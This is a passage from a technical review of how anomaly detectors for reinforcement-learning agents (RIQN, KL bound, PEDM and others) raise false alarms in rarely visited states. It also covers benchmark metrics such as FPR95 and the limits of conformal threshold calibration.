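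In MiniGrid, the small grid world with a door, RIQN's false positive rate was 52%, compared with 3% for the pixel comparison and at most 1% for the KL bound. RIQN reacted to a new patch of lava an average of 0.1 steps sooner than the KL bound. It took 6.3 steps to react to a change called Teleport, which the KL bound detected immediately.

On simulated robots, RIQN detected changes quickly but raised many false alarms. Its false positive rate averaged 27.5% over four of them, never fell below 5%, and reached 68% on a three-dimensional version of CartPole. On that task it reacted to six different alterations within 1.7 to 6.2 steps on average, while the KL bound took between 2.9 and 51.9 steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that RIQN may owe its speed to its many false alarms, and the results for one alteration, increased damping, support this. RIQN's alarm came after 1.7 steps with an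 AUROC of only 0.52, while the KL bound took 25 steps with an AUROC of 0.77. RIQN's scores barely distinguished the altered robot from the normal one, so its quick alarm is better explained by the alarm being on most of the time.

The KL bound raises few false alarms, but it does not always detect changes well. On a four-legged robot with altered damping, it took 90 and 113 steps to react, and its AUROC was 0.51. On Freeway, Zollicoffer and colleagues tried the same rule with a different world model, a transformer. The false positive rate stayed at 1% or less, but the average delay rose from almost zero to between 3 and 13 steps. They link this to states that the transformer had seen too rarely in training. A low false positive rate in unaltered runs is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a detector will react to a change.

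Zollicoffer and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether the false alarm rates, such as RIQN's 17% in Boxing and the KL bound's 1%, refer to steps or episodes. If RIQN raised alarms independently on 17% of steps in Boxing, its first alarm would come after about six steps on average, whatever happened in the game. Yet it took an average of 509 steps to react to one of the alterations. Perhaps the false alarms came in long unbroken runs, or the rate counts episodes. The alteration may also have lowered the detector's scores, since the AUROC for it was 0.38, below chance.

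### False alarms when 95% of faults must be caught

OOD-RL-Bench, the lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, reports false alarms as FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The same policy flew thirty flights to fit the detectors and twenty more to test each of nine faults.

Five of the faults alter the record after the flight: noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and delayed readings. The other four act on the lander while it flies: a stuck engine command, movements multiplied by a constant, movements multiplied only when the main engine fires, and movements multiplied by a factor that grows over 200 steps.

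Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM had the lowest FPR95, at 37.8%. A detector that summarises the last few readings with descriptive statistics was nearly as low, at 38.4%. The averages for the others were 60.9% for kernel density, 64.2% for ensemble disagreement, 66.8% for an autoencoder (which scores how badly a network reconstructs its input after compressing it), 74.2% for the detector of diverging trajectories, 74.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 80.6% for CUSUM. A detector with no information would average 95%.

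These averages combine faults that are almost trivial to detect with faults that almost no detector can detect. The detector with descriptive statistics had an FPR95 of 0.0% for noise, dropped readings and shuffled readings, but 94.5% on its worst fault. PEDM's ranged from 0.8% to 87.6%. For changes in the lander's own motion, which a dynamics model should be good at detecting, PEDM's FPR95 was 17.0% when all movements were scaled, 48.7% when the scaling grew gradually, and 87.6% when the scaling applied only to the main engine.

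The labels partly explain that last figure, because they mark every step after the onset as anomalous, whether or not the main engine fires. If the engine fires on 30 of 100 such steps, even a perfect detector of odd movements would catch only those 30. To catch 95, it has to lower its threshold until 65 of the 70 ordinary-looking steps also raise an alarm, and at that threshold about 93% of fault-free steps would too. Some after-effects of the fault probably show up between firings, so the real figure can be lower. But much of it comes from requiring a one-step detector to flag steps on which nothing unusual happens.

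Severity matters as much as the type of fault. Mittag and colleagues ran PEDM on five strengths of the fault that scales all movements:

| Each movement multiplied by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The false positive rate falls by three quarters from the top of the table to the bottom because the threshold rises. Neither the detector nor the fault-free behavior changes. A strong fault produces high scores, so 95% of them still exceed a high threshold, while few scores from nominal steps do. PEDM's average over nine faults includes the 17.0% rate for the strongest version of this fault. Using the weakest version instead would raise the average from 37.8% to 43.6%.

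FPR95 therefore measures how far a particular fault stands out from nominal flight. PEDM's average does not mean that an operator would see alarms on 38% of normal steps, because nobody can set a threshold from the scores of a fault that hasn't happened yet. PEDM's own threshold in the benchmark is much stricter and presumably raises few false alarms. In one respect, though, FPR95 may understate false alarms. Mittag and colleagues compute it separately for each flight and then average, so each flight gets a threshold fitted to it, whereas a detector in service has to use one threshold for all flights.

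Mittag and Dazeley extended the benchmark to six environments and fifteen detectors, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Their method, which compares forward and backward transition likelihoods, had the lowest FPR95, at 12.8% (confidence interval 11.8% to 13.9%). This average covers only the four anomaly types that qualified in all six environments, so comparing it with PEDM's 37.8% on the lander is less informative than comparing the two methods within this study, where the new method's FPR95 was lower by a statistically significant margin. They also fixed the severity of each anomaly before looking at any detector's scores. Severity affects FPR95 so strongly that choosing it afterwards could make almost any detector look good.

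### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

In tests like those of Danesh and Fern, the nominal steps come early in a run and the anomalous steps come late, so a detector whose scores rise during every run will appear to detect the fault. For example, a run might score 1, 2 and 3 before the onset and 3, 4 and 5 after it, when a fault-free run would have had the same scores. Comparing the late steps with the early ones gives an AUROC of 0.94, even though the fault had no effect. Comparing them with the same steps of the fault-free run gives the correct value of 0.5.

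Detector scores often drift during fault-free flights, as Mittag and colleagues showed with a null test that labels the late steps of these flights as anomalous. Six of the eight detectors had an AUROC well above 0.5: 0.81 for the detector of diverging trajectories, and between 0.64 and 0.68 for PEDM, ensemble disagreement, the Mahalanobis distance, the descriptive statistics and CUSUM. The autoencoder was close to chance at 0.46. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.38, so its scores tended to be higher early in a flight than late. In the larger study, Mittag and Dazeley found that eight of fifteen detectors appeared to detect faults in runs that had none.

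Haider and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in reverse. They disturbed robots so slightly, by about 1%, that the policy's reward hardly changed. This is almost a null test, so a detector should score about 0.5. On CartPole, PEDM scored 0.55, but an isolation forest scored 0.23 and a Gaussian density 0.27. Their explanation was again the short starting phase, which made the nominal steps look more anomalous than the disturbed ones.

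OOD-RL-Bench removes this advantage by comparing each faulty flight with the same time period in a fault-free flight that has the same random seed. With times matched this way, PEDM's average AUROC falls from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its apparent ability to detect faults was real. Matching can also change the conclusion of a comparison between methods. In a pilot with one policy, Mittag and Dazeley found that taking the action into account added about 0.09 to the AUROC, but it added only 0.01 with matched times and ten policies.

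Matching corrects the evaluation but does not change the detector. A deployed detector has no matched flight to compare with, and a single threshold will produce more false alarms in the parts of the flight where nominal scores are higher. If a threshold flags 1% of nominal steps overall, nearly all of them could fall in the last third of each flight. The published FPR95 values also cannot show whether false alarms cluster early in the flight. They cover only the steps after the onset, so a detector could alarm on every normal approach in the first 166 steps without raising its FPR95.

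The twins also separate in height and speed once a fault acts on the lander in flight, and the comparison deliberately includes those differences. Kernel density was the best detector for a stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues caution that it reacts to the states the stuck engine soon carries the lander into, which are rare in nominal flight, rather than to the fault itself. Presumably it would react the same way to a healthy lander that reached those states by another route. Even so, its FPR95 for this fault was 50.9%, the lowest of any detector.

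### Why the rates do not form a ranking

False alarm rates from different studies are hard to compare. RIQN had a rate of 17% on a CartPole task in one study and 68% on a different CartPole task in another. Danesh and Fern gave it 4 to 28 numbers describing the machine's state, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues gave it images, even for the robot tasks. The studies also used different alarm settings. Neither figure is wrong, but they can't be used to predict how RIQN would do on a third version of CartPole or to rank it against PEDM, whose 37.8% is an FPR95.

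False positive rates also depend on how each study labels its data. Prashant and colleagues count rarely visited states as out-of-distribution and Mittag and colleagues do not, so identical detectors that raise the same alarms on the same flights could receive different false positive rates. Haider and colleagues report AUROC and F1 instead of a false positive rate. They also consider it acceptable to miss a disturbance too weak to affect the agent's reward. Someone who shares that view might drop the weakest disturbances from the severity table, and those rows have the highest false positive rates.

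The choice of which results to report also matters. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors that measure the agent's uncertainty about the value of its actions, rather than the transition scores discussed so far. They altered gravity, masses, lengths and forces by factors of up to ten on CartPole and twenty on a pendulum, selected the versions in which the trained agent failed, and reported each detector's best AUROC among them. An ensemble's best on CartPole was 0.993, with a pole four times the normal length. Such a result shows that a detector can work, but not how many false alarms to expect for changes the experimenter did not select. In their plot of one pendulum detector, uncertainty rises above the alarm threshold in the middle of the episode even in the unaltered environment. With five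 times the normal gravity, it does so at the beginning and occasionally later. The detector's AUROC for that gravity was 0.727, the highest in their pendulum tests.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the detectors face the same runs and labels. They provide solid evidence that RIQN raises many more false alarms than the KL bound on Atari images, and that PEDM outperforms CUSUM on the lander, at least for the one policy and nine faults tested. Tuning can still bias these comparisons. Zollicoffer and colleagues made adjustments that should have helped RIQN, but they changed only the threshold and slack of a method built for a different kind of input.

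### Nominal steps from a policy that keeps to its habits

All these rates come from nominal runs, in which the agent behaved as usual. Danesh and Fern took their nominal steps from the same policy that produced the 10,000 trajectories used for fitting. Zollicoffer and colleagues returned the agent to its own training environment. In OOD-RL-Bench, a single policy checkpoint flew both the thirty flights used for fitting and the fault-free twins used for testing. The larger study by Mittag and Dazeley used ten policies and shows how much a result depends on the policy, but its twins also repeat the same flights without the fault.

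States that are rare in the fitting data are about equally rare in the test data, so they barely affect the measured false positive rate. Suppose a lander's detector alarms on 1% of nominal steps in familiar states and 60% in unfamiliar ones. If one test step in a thousand is unfamiliar, the measured rate is 1.06%, which looks excellent. If the lander later works from a new launch site and spends a fifth of its time in unfamiliar states, the rate rises to 12.8%, even though the physics, sensors, detector and threshold are unchanged.

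A larger test of the same kind would not help much. The twenty twins for one fault in OOD-RL-Bench supply at most 6,680 fault-free steps after the onset. If one step in a thousand is in an unfamiliar state, that gives about seven such steps, probably in one or two clusters. Seven steps are too few to distinguish a detector that alarms on 60% of unfamiliar states from one that alarms on 20%. Ten times as many flights would give about seventy, but still only from the unfamiliar states that this policy happens to reach.

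To measure the false-alarm rate in rarely visited states, an experimenter has to send the agent there on purpose, by using unusual starting positions or a different policy, without changing the dynamics. Zollicoffer and colleagues did something close to this with their unexplored door. The KL bound had raised almost no false alarms in ordinary MiniGrid runs, but in this test it flagged ordinary transitions as novel.

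## Why do rarely visited but harmless states set off alarms?

A lander that falls unusually fast under ordinary gravity obeys the same physics as one that descends slowly, yet its transitions can receive high anomaly scores. The model may have had too little data on fast descents, outcomes may vary more at high speed, the particular outcome may have been possible but unlikely, or the score may measure rarity directly. Recording more flights by the same agent helps with only some of these causes.

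### Noise and model error

Take one number in the lander's state, such as its speed, and write its next value as

s′ = f(s, a) + ε.

Here f(s, a) is the average outcome of action a in state s, and ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A dynamics model predicts f̂(s, a), so its error is ε plus the gap between f and f̂. The expected squared error is

E[(s′ − f̂(s, a))²] = σ² + (f(s, a) − f̂(s, a))².

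Squaring the sum also produces a cross term, 2ε(f − f̂), but it averages to zero because the noise in a new step is independent of the existing model. The other two terms are the environment's noise, which remains even if the model is perfect, and the model's own squared error, which tends to grow where data are scarce.

A change in the dynamics also increases the prediction error by widening the gap between the true dynamics f and the learned model f̂. Doubling gravity, for example, moves f away from f̂, whereas a model that extrapolates badly to a rarely visited state was never close to f there. If the noise and the gap are the same, both cases produce the same distribution of errors, so a detector that uses only the size of the error can't tell them apart.

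Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds 2.576σ in either direction. The false alarm rate then depends on how good the prediction is:

| The model's prediction in this state | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Exactly right, after very many visits | 1.0% |
| Average of ten visits | 1.4% |
| Average of two visits | 3.5% |
| Outcome of a single visit | 6.9% |
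| Extrapolated, wrong by σ | 5.8% |
| Extrapolated, wrong by 2σ | 28% |
| Extrapolated, wrong by 3σ | 66% |

After a single visit to a state, the model predicts what happened that time, including the noise. The error on the next visit is the difference between two independent noise values, which has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of about 1.41σ. The threshold is then only 1.82 of these standard deviations from zero, and 6.9% of errors exceed it. After n visits the variance is σ²(1 + 1/n), so the extra false alarms quickly decrease as n grows. If the model has no data for a state and its extrapolation is wrong by 3σ, the errors center on 3σ, which is past the threshold, so about two thirds of the steps raise an alarm.

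By this calculation, a state with even a few visits is a minor problem on average, and the serious problem is states outside the data. But the 6.9% is an average over many possible first visits, and the rate for a single state can be much higher. If the only visit coincided with a 2σ gust, the model is wrong by 2σ every time the lander returns, and 28% of those steps raise a false alarm. Further visits don't average out the error because the model stays the same once fitting ends, which is one reason false alarms cluster.

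Neural networks share what they learn between similar states instead of keeping a separate average for each, so one visit may be enough in a well-covered region but may hardly affect the prediction far from the rest of the data. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, isolated the effect of data quantity with handwritten digits. They trained a network to imitate a second network with fixed, random weights. The training images were a mixture of zeros and one other digit, in proportions that varied while the total stayed the same. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the training targets had no noise and the whole drop was in the model's own error.

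### Noise that varies between states

The table above assumes the same σ everywhere. If gusts double σ in one part of the flight, a detector with a threshold set for calm air will raise false alarms on 20% of the steps there, even if its model is perfect. If gusts triple σ, the rate is 39%.

More training can't remove prediction error caused by randomness, as a grid world in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) illustrates. A world model has to predict the 200 pixels that the agent sees in each cell of a 30-by-30 grid. In 450 cells, the picture is predictable. In the noisy cells, every pixel is 0 or 1 at random on each visit. The best prediction for such a pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the average distance between the predicted and actual pictures can't fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. In the predictable cells, the error had already fallen to about 2.3 after 35,000 steps of random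 exploration.

If an agent's usual route kept to the predictable cells, an engineer would set the alarm threshold from the prediction errors in those cells. Every step into a noisy cell would then raise a false alarm, even if the model had trained on that cell a million times. Researchers who reward agents for finding surprising states call this the noisy-TV problem, because such an agent can end up watching a screen of static.

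Some apparent noise comes from missing information, which Burda and colleagues list as a separate source of prediction error. The lander's eight state variables don't include the wind, so a model that receives only those variables has to treat gusts as random.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* divides each error by the predicted standard deviation. This is little help in a rarely visited state, because a single visit supplies only one outcome, which is not enough to estimate the spread.

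### Possible but unlikely outcomes

If the model is perfect and uses the correct σ in every state, the scaled error exceeds 2.576 on 1% of nominal steps. A flight of 500 steps then has five false alarms on average. These alarms come from the tail of the noise and occur at the same rate in familiar and unfamiliar states.

Scores based on likelihood add a complication. Such a detector scores an outcome by −log q(s′ | s, a), where q is the probability that the model gives it. If p is the true distribution of outcomes, the average score, called the cross-entropy, is

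H(p, q) = KL[p || q] + H(p).

The divergence KL[p || q] is zero when the model is perfect, but the entropy H(p), which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, remains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, suggests using only the divergence to reward exploration, so that the reward falls to zero once the model matches the truth, even in unpredictable states. A detector can't compute the divergence directly because that would require knowing p.

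Suppose one state has 1,000 equally likely outcomes and another has two, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. A perfect model gives every outcome of the first state a score of −ln 0.001, or 6.9. The two outcomes of the second state score 0.01 and 4.6. With a threshold of 5, every step from the first state raises a false alarm and no step from the second does.

With normally distributed noise, the effect is smaller but still considerable. The rates below are for a perfect model in a state where σ is ten times its usual value, with each threshold set to give 1% false alarms in ordinary states.

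| Score | False alarms in the noisy state |
|---|---|
| Size of the error | 80% |
| Negative log density | 15% |
| Error divided by the correct σ | 1% |

Densities also depend on how an engineer records the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine how a change of variables affects densities and conclude that using them to detect anomalies relies on strong, usually unstated assumptions. For example, suppose a lander's speed in nominal flight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All speeds in that range then have the same density, so none looks unusual. If the engineer records the square of the speed instead, the density is 5 at a speed of 0.1 but 0.56 at a speed of 0.9. The fast descent now looks nine times as rare as the slow one, although the flights are the same and the density is exactly right in both cases.

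### Scores that measure rarity

A density score computed on states gives rare states high scores by design. If a state takes up one step in 10,000, its score is −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2. Recording more steps makes the estimate more accurate, but the score stays near 9.2 because the state is just as rare.

Ensemble disagreement depends on how many times a state was visited, whereas a density score depends on the state's share of all visits. If a state occurs once every ten thousand steps, a recording of ten million steps would give the networks about a thousand examples of it, which should be enough for them to agree. A longer recording can therefore stop the false alarms from a disagreement score but not those from a density score.

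Exploration research uses these quantities because they are high in rarely visited states, which is also why they cause false alarms here. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching new states. Burda and colleagues mention bonuses of 1/n and 1/√n for a state with n previous visits. Their own method uses the error of the network that imitates a fixed, random one. The target depends only on the agent's current observation, so the error can't reflect a change in the dynamics unless that change leads to unfamiliar observations.

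"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al., 2018) plots an exploration bonus, which tends to be higher for observations unlike those the agent has seen before, over one episode of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. The largest spike came when the agent interacted with a torch, which was new to it. The game's rules never changed, so a detector that used this bonus as its score, with a threshold below those spikes, would have raised a false alarm each time.

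It is also hard to say how many visits such a score needs before it settles. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus of Burda and colleagues shrinks with repeated visits at a rate that depends on the details of training, and that it is not a visit count. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) combines a count with a measure of model error to decide which stored experiences a world model should train on next, so a high value leads to more training instead of an alarm.

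Some detectors are designed to respond to rarity. Prashant and colleagues chose a type of autoencoder because it reconstructs a transition well only if similar ones were common in its training data. In all four of their environments, the detector was better at separating rare, unpredictable states from common, predictable ones than at separating altered environments from unaltered ones. The AUROCs for these two tasks were 0.852 and 0.762 on the lander, and 0.936 and 0.814 on Ant, a four-legged robot. They count the first number in each pair as a success, but if only changed dynamics justify an alarm, that number indicates how readily the detector raises false ones.

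Prashant and colleagues also claim that probabilistic dynamics models do not detect a lack of data. They left the entry for PEDM, an ensemble of such models, blank in the test on rare states, so their results neither support nor refute the claim. The decomposition of the error suggests that PEDM's scores will also rise wherever all of its networks extrapolate badly.

### How a finished policy narrows its data

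Which states are rare depends mostly on the agent's behavior. Early in training, the lander fires its engines more or less at random and reaches many different positions. Suppose a state occurs only after three particular wrong actions in a row. A lander that picks among its four actions at random with equal probability makes that sequence once in 64 attempts, on average. A trained policy that departs from its preferred action 1% of the time, and then picks among the other three with equal probability, makes it about once in 27 million attempts. Over 15,000 attempts, the expected number of occurrences falls from about 234 to 0.0006.

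Data recorded only after training ends, as in the work of Haider and colleagues, covers mainly the narrow range of states that the trained policy visits. A world model that trains alongside the policy also learns from the policy's early mistakes, but that data may later be discarded. In the setup of Zollicoffer and colleagues, the agent stores at most two million steps and discards the oldest first. As the policy improves, the world model trains more and more on the few routes that lead to high reward.

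Recoveries therefore look anomalous. If something knocks the lander sideways, the knock may be a real anomaly, but every step of the recovery follows ordinary physics. The lander seldom tips over under a good policy, so the records contain few recoveries, and the detector may keep raising alarms until the lander is upright again.

New starting positions can make the problem worse, because some ordinary states are impossible to reach from the old ones. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its policy from a usual start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy could reach from there. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from that start. In the paper's example, an agent has to move right at every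 step, so it can never visit the corners above and below its starting square. If someone places it in a corner, it moves by the same rules as before, but no amount of exploration from the usual start could have supplied data on that corner.

They also tested the effect of such a state on a policy in Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid. They filled in one line segment before the start, which put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

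Changing the goal can change the agent's actions as well as the states it visits. Suppose the trained policy always fires the main engine at a certain height. A dynamics model trained on records of those flights can predict the slowdown from the height alone, without learning the engine's effect. If the landing pad moves and the lander now coasts at that height, the model may still predict that it will slow down. That prediction is wrong because the combination of state and action is new, even though the state is familiar and the physics is unchanged.

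Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, show how narrow an agent's habits can be. They trained 160 agents on four simulated robots and, without changing the dynamics, let one agent take over in the middle of another's successful run. The agent failed if the simulator ended the run, for example because the robot fell over. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, agents trained with the common algorithm PPO failed 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own states and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, an algorithm that encourages exploration, the rates were 0.92% and 38.0%.

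Lan and colleagues also projected 5,000 states from each of six Humanoid agents onto a plane and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Such projections can exaggerate gaps, but the failure rates also suggest that the agents visit different states. Lan and colleagues observed that each SAC agent kept its balance with its own fixed posture as it ran. A detector fitted to one agent's runs would therefore have very little data on the states another agent visits, although both agents run well and obey the same physics. The study did not test any transition detectors, so the size of the effect on false alarms is unknown.

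The high failure rates suggest that an alarm in an unfamiliar state is often useful. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) relies on this idea. Its method uses high world-model error as a sign that the policy also has low confidence, because both learned from the same data.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. On Ant, which is hard to knock over, agents that took over from other agents failed in only 2% to 10% of cases, so most alarms there would be needless. Even on Humanoid, many unfamiliar states were harmless. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents and did not fall, they earned an average of 2,733 points over the next 500 steps, nearly the same as the 2,743 earned by the agents they replaced. Yet their estimates of future reward averaged only 305 in these harmless states, compared with 590 in states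 from their own runs and 103 in states where they went on to fall.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the world model's surprise with the policy's entropy, which is high when the agent spreads probability across many actions. They found only a weak relationship at every stage of training. High surprise is therefore a poor indicator that the policy is uncertain about which action to take, although a policy with low entropy can still favor the wrong action.

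### The back of the door

The clearest test of a narrowed world model is a small MiniGrid experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues. Starting on the left of a small grid, the agent learned to go through a door and reach a goal on the right. It could turn around and look at the back of the door at any time, but the task didn't require this and it earned no reward. The policy soon stopped doing it, so the world model got hardly any images of the back of the door.

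In the FakeGoal test environment, the goal no longer works. Zollicoffer and colleagues write in one passage that the agent had already completed its task, and in another that it started on the right of the door. In both accounts, the agent sees the door from behind. Their detector, the KL bound, flagged this as a novelty. They suspect the alarm came from a view in which nothing seemed to be on the other side of the open door.

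To score the detectors, the paper "tentatively" counts only transitions in which the agent interacts with the fake goal as novel. Every other transition counts as normal, including the view of the door from behind, so an alarm at that view is a false positive. The choice is provisional because the view really was new to the agent.

They then trained another agent from both sides of the door and applied the same rule to it, under the name KLExplored. The results were:

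| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL bound | 0.49 |
| Pixel comparison | 0.46 |
| RIQN | 0.21 |
| KLExplored | 0.91 |

The difference between 0.49 and 0.91 is strong evidence that the training data caused the false alarms, because the detection rule stayed the same. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the detector no longer flagging the view of the door. They retrained only the KL bound this way, so it is unknown whether the other two detectors would have improved as much.

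Accuracy is hard to interpret here because it combines false alarms with missed novelties, and Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report how many transitions were normal and how many involved the fake goal. If 10% involved the fake goal, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.90, almost as well as KLExplored. The KL bound's accuracy of 0.49 would then mean false alarms on at least 46% of the normal transitions. If half involved the fake goal, the KL bound's errors could be almost entirely missed novelties. The result also comes from a single small environment, and the second agent may have taken a different route through it.

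The KL bound raised almost no false alarms in ordinary MiniGrid runs, but the problem could hardly have appeared there. Those runs used the original environment and a policy that did not need to look back, so they contained few such views, if any.

The rule also makes no allowance for unfamiliar views. Training reduces how much an image changes the forecast made from the agent's history, but only for transitions in the training data. Zollicoffer and colleagues observed that early in training, before the world model had learned much, the rule flagged every new observation. The world model had probably never got much beyond that stage for the back of the door. The history gives a poor forecast of the view, which raises the left side of the rule's inequality. The estimate from the image alone is probably poor too, because the network was trained on so few similar images, and this lowers the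 limit on the right.

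## Can a calibrated threshold keep false alarms rare?

An engineer can make false alarms rare by raising the threshold until few nominal steps score above it, whatever the cause of their high scores. With conformal calibration, the engineer can choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below a chosen limit, whatever the distribution of the scores. The limit holds only if the steps in service resemble the nominal steps used to set the threshold. It also applies to the average rate over all steps, so a rarely visited state can still raise a false alarm nearly every time.

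### Ranking a new score

The engineer fits the detector, records n more nominal transitions and scores them. When a new transition arrives, the detector counts how many of these held-out scores are at least as high as the new one and computes

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if p ≤ α, where α is the false positive rate the engineer will accept. With n = 999 held-out scores and α = 1%, the new score must be among the ten highest of all 1,000. This is equivalent to an ordinary threshold at the tenth-highest held-out score.

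If nothing has changed since calibration, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it. In general,

P(false alarm) ≤ α.

This argument requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument holds even if the dynamics model is bad, because the model also makes large errors on the held-out steps, which raises the threshold. Even a detector that scored each step with a random number would keep false alarms within the limit, so the guarantee doesn't show that a detector can recognize a fault.

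The number of held-out scores limits how low α can be. With 99 scores, a new score must exceed all of them to reach p = 1%, and with fewer, p can never get that low. If the scores are exchangeable, a threshold at the highest of n held-out scores has a false positive rate of at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% with 1,000 scores and 0.02% with 5,000.

The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. For independent scores and α = 1%, the false-alarm rate from a single set of 999 calibration scores has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 99 scores, the standard deviation is about one point, as large as the 1% limit.

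Calibration on held-out scores works well when the same policy generates both the calibration and test steps. In the six-environment study by Mittag and Dazeley, each policy ran twenty calibration episodes and twenty test episodes. They set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, which should give about 5% false alarms. On the fault-free test episodes, fourteen of the fifteen detectors had average false alarm rates between 4.7% and 5.1%. The best and worst detectors both had a rate of 5.0%, although their FPR95 figures were 12.8% and 82.9%.

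### Correlated steps and changed policies

High scores tend to follow one another within a flight, so its steps are not exchangeable. Suppose one flight in twenty is gusty, and every step of a gusty flight scores higher than any step of a calm one. An engineer records twenty flights of 500 steps each, pools the 10,000 scores and sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

There is a 36% chance that none of the twenty flights is gusty. The threshold then lies among the calm scores, and every step of every later gusty flight raises a false alarm, for an overall rate of about 6%. If one of the twenty flights is gusty, the overall rate is 1%, as intended, and if more are gusty, it is lower. Averaged over all possible sets of twenty flights, the rate is 2.6% rather than 1%, because the 10,000 scores contain only twenty independent samples of the weather.

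Mittag and Dazeley's results show signs of such clustering. The CUSUM detector raised alarms on 5.1% of nominal steps. If those alarms had been independent, there would have been one about every twenty steps, yet the detector took an average of 182.5 steps to react to a fault. Its false alarms probably came in long runs with long gaps between them, although some faults may also have lowered its scores.

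Scores that drift during a flight cause a similar problem, because late steps are not interchangeable with early ones. Mittag and Dazeley found that model errors tend to rise late in an episode, particularly near contact with the ground. Calibrating their detector by timestep shortened its average detection delay by about 16 steps compared with using a single nominal profile for the whole episode. But this correction depends on the policy's timing. A lander that takes twice as long to descend will still be in the air at the timesteps calibrated for touchdown.

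An engineer can also calibrate on whole episodes, by taking the highest score from each nominal flight and ranking a new flight's highest score among them. Separate flights by one policy under the same conditions can be exchangeable even though their steps are not, and the limit then applies to the share of flights with any false alarm. This requires many more flights, at least 99 for a limit of 1%. With twenty flights, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

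The same study set this kind of threshold for DEXTER+C, which adds up scores over an episode. The 95th percentile of twenty peaks lies between the two highest. Even if all the flights are exchangeable, a new flight's peak has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the highest and a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding the second-highest, so the expected share of flights with a false alarm is between 4.8% and 9.5%.

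Accounting for correlated steps doesn't help if a new policy or launch site takes the agent to other states, because the calibration flights then come from a different distribution than the new flights. Mittag and Dazeley calibrated every detector separately for each of their ten policies per environment, so their false-alarm rates of about 5% show that calibration works for the policy that supplied the data, but not how a threshold would perform after a change of policy.

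### An average over states

Even when the scores are exchangeable, the limit applies to the false positive rate averaged over all nominal steps, not to the rate in each state. In a hypothetical example, rarely visited states make up 0.5% of the calibration steps, and 80% of the steps in them raise an alarm, while all other states have a false positive rate of 0.6%.

| | Share of steps | Alarm rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
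|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: rare states | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Calibration: other states | 99.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Later service: rare states | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Later service: other states | 95% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The overall false alarm rate in calibration is 1.0%, as intended, but four out of five steps in rare states raise an alarm. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss this. If the lander later spends 5% of its time in those states, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, and nearly nine in ten false alarms come from the rare states.

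The engineer could recalibrate on the new flights to bring the overall false alarm rate back to 1%. But rare states now make up 5% of the steps, so their rate would have to fall from 80% to at most 20%, even if there were no false alarms in other states. With a single threshold, this means raising it for every state, which makes faults harder to catch in familiar states too.

A separate threshold for every state would need too much data. With m calibration visits to a state, the lowest false positive rate that ranking can guarantee for that state is 1/(m + 1), or 50% after a single visit. A rate of 1% requires 99 visits, which takes about a million nominal steps if the state occurs once in 10,000 steps. An engineer can reduce the amount of data needed by grouping similar states and giving each group its own threshold, provided the calibration data contain enough visits to each group.

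### A guarantee of catching anomalies

Prashant and colleagues make the stronger claim that conformal prediction guarantees the detector will catch a chosen share of out-of-distribution transitions. If this guarantee held, an engineer could limit missed faults without having seen any faults.

Prashant and colleagues' detector is an ensemble of N = 5 conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs), each trained from different random starting weights. Each CVAE has an encoder, which compresses the next state into a short random code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the next state from that code. Both also receive the current state as a label. The action is not an input, because the policy determines it from the current state. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the actual next state and the rebuilt one.

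Calibration runs the policy for M steps in the training environment, collects all five errors at each step, and sorts the resulting 5M errors from smallest to largest. The user chooses δ, and the threshold is the error at position 5δM in the sorted list. In operation, the detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a transition are at or above the threshold. The paper states that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ.

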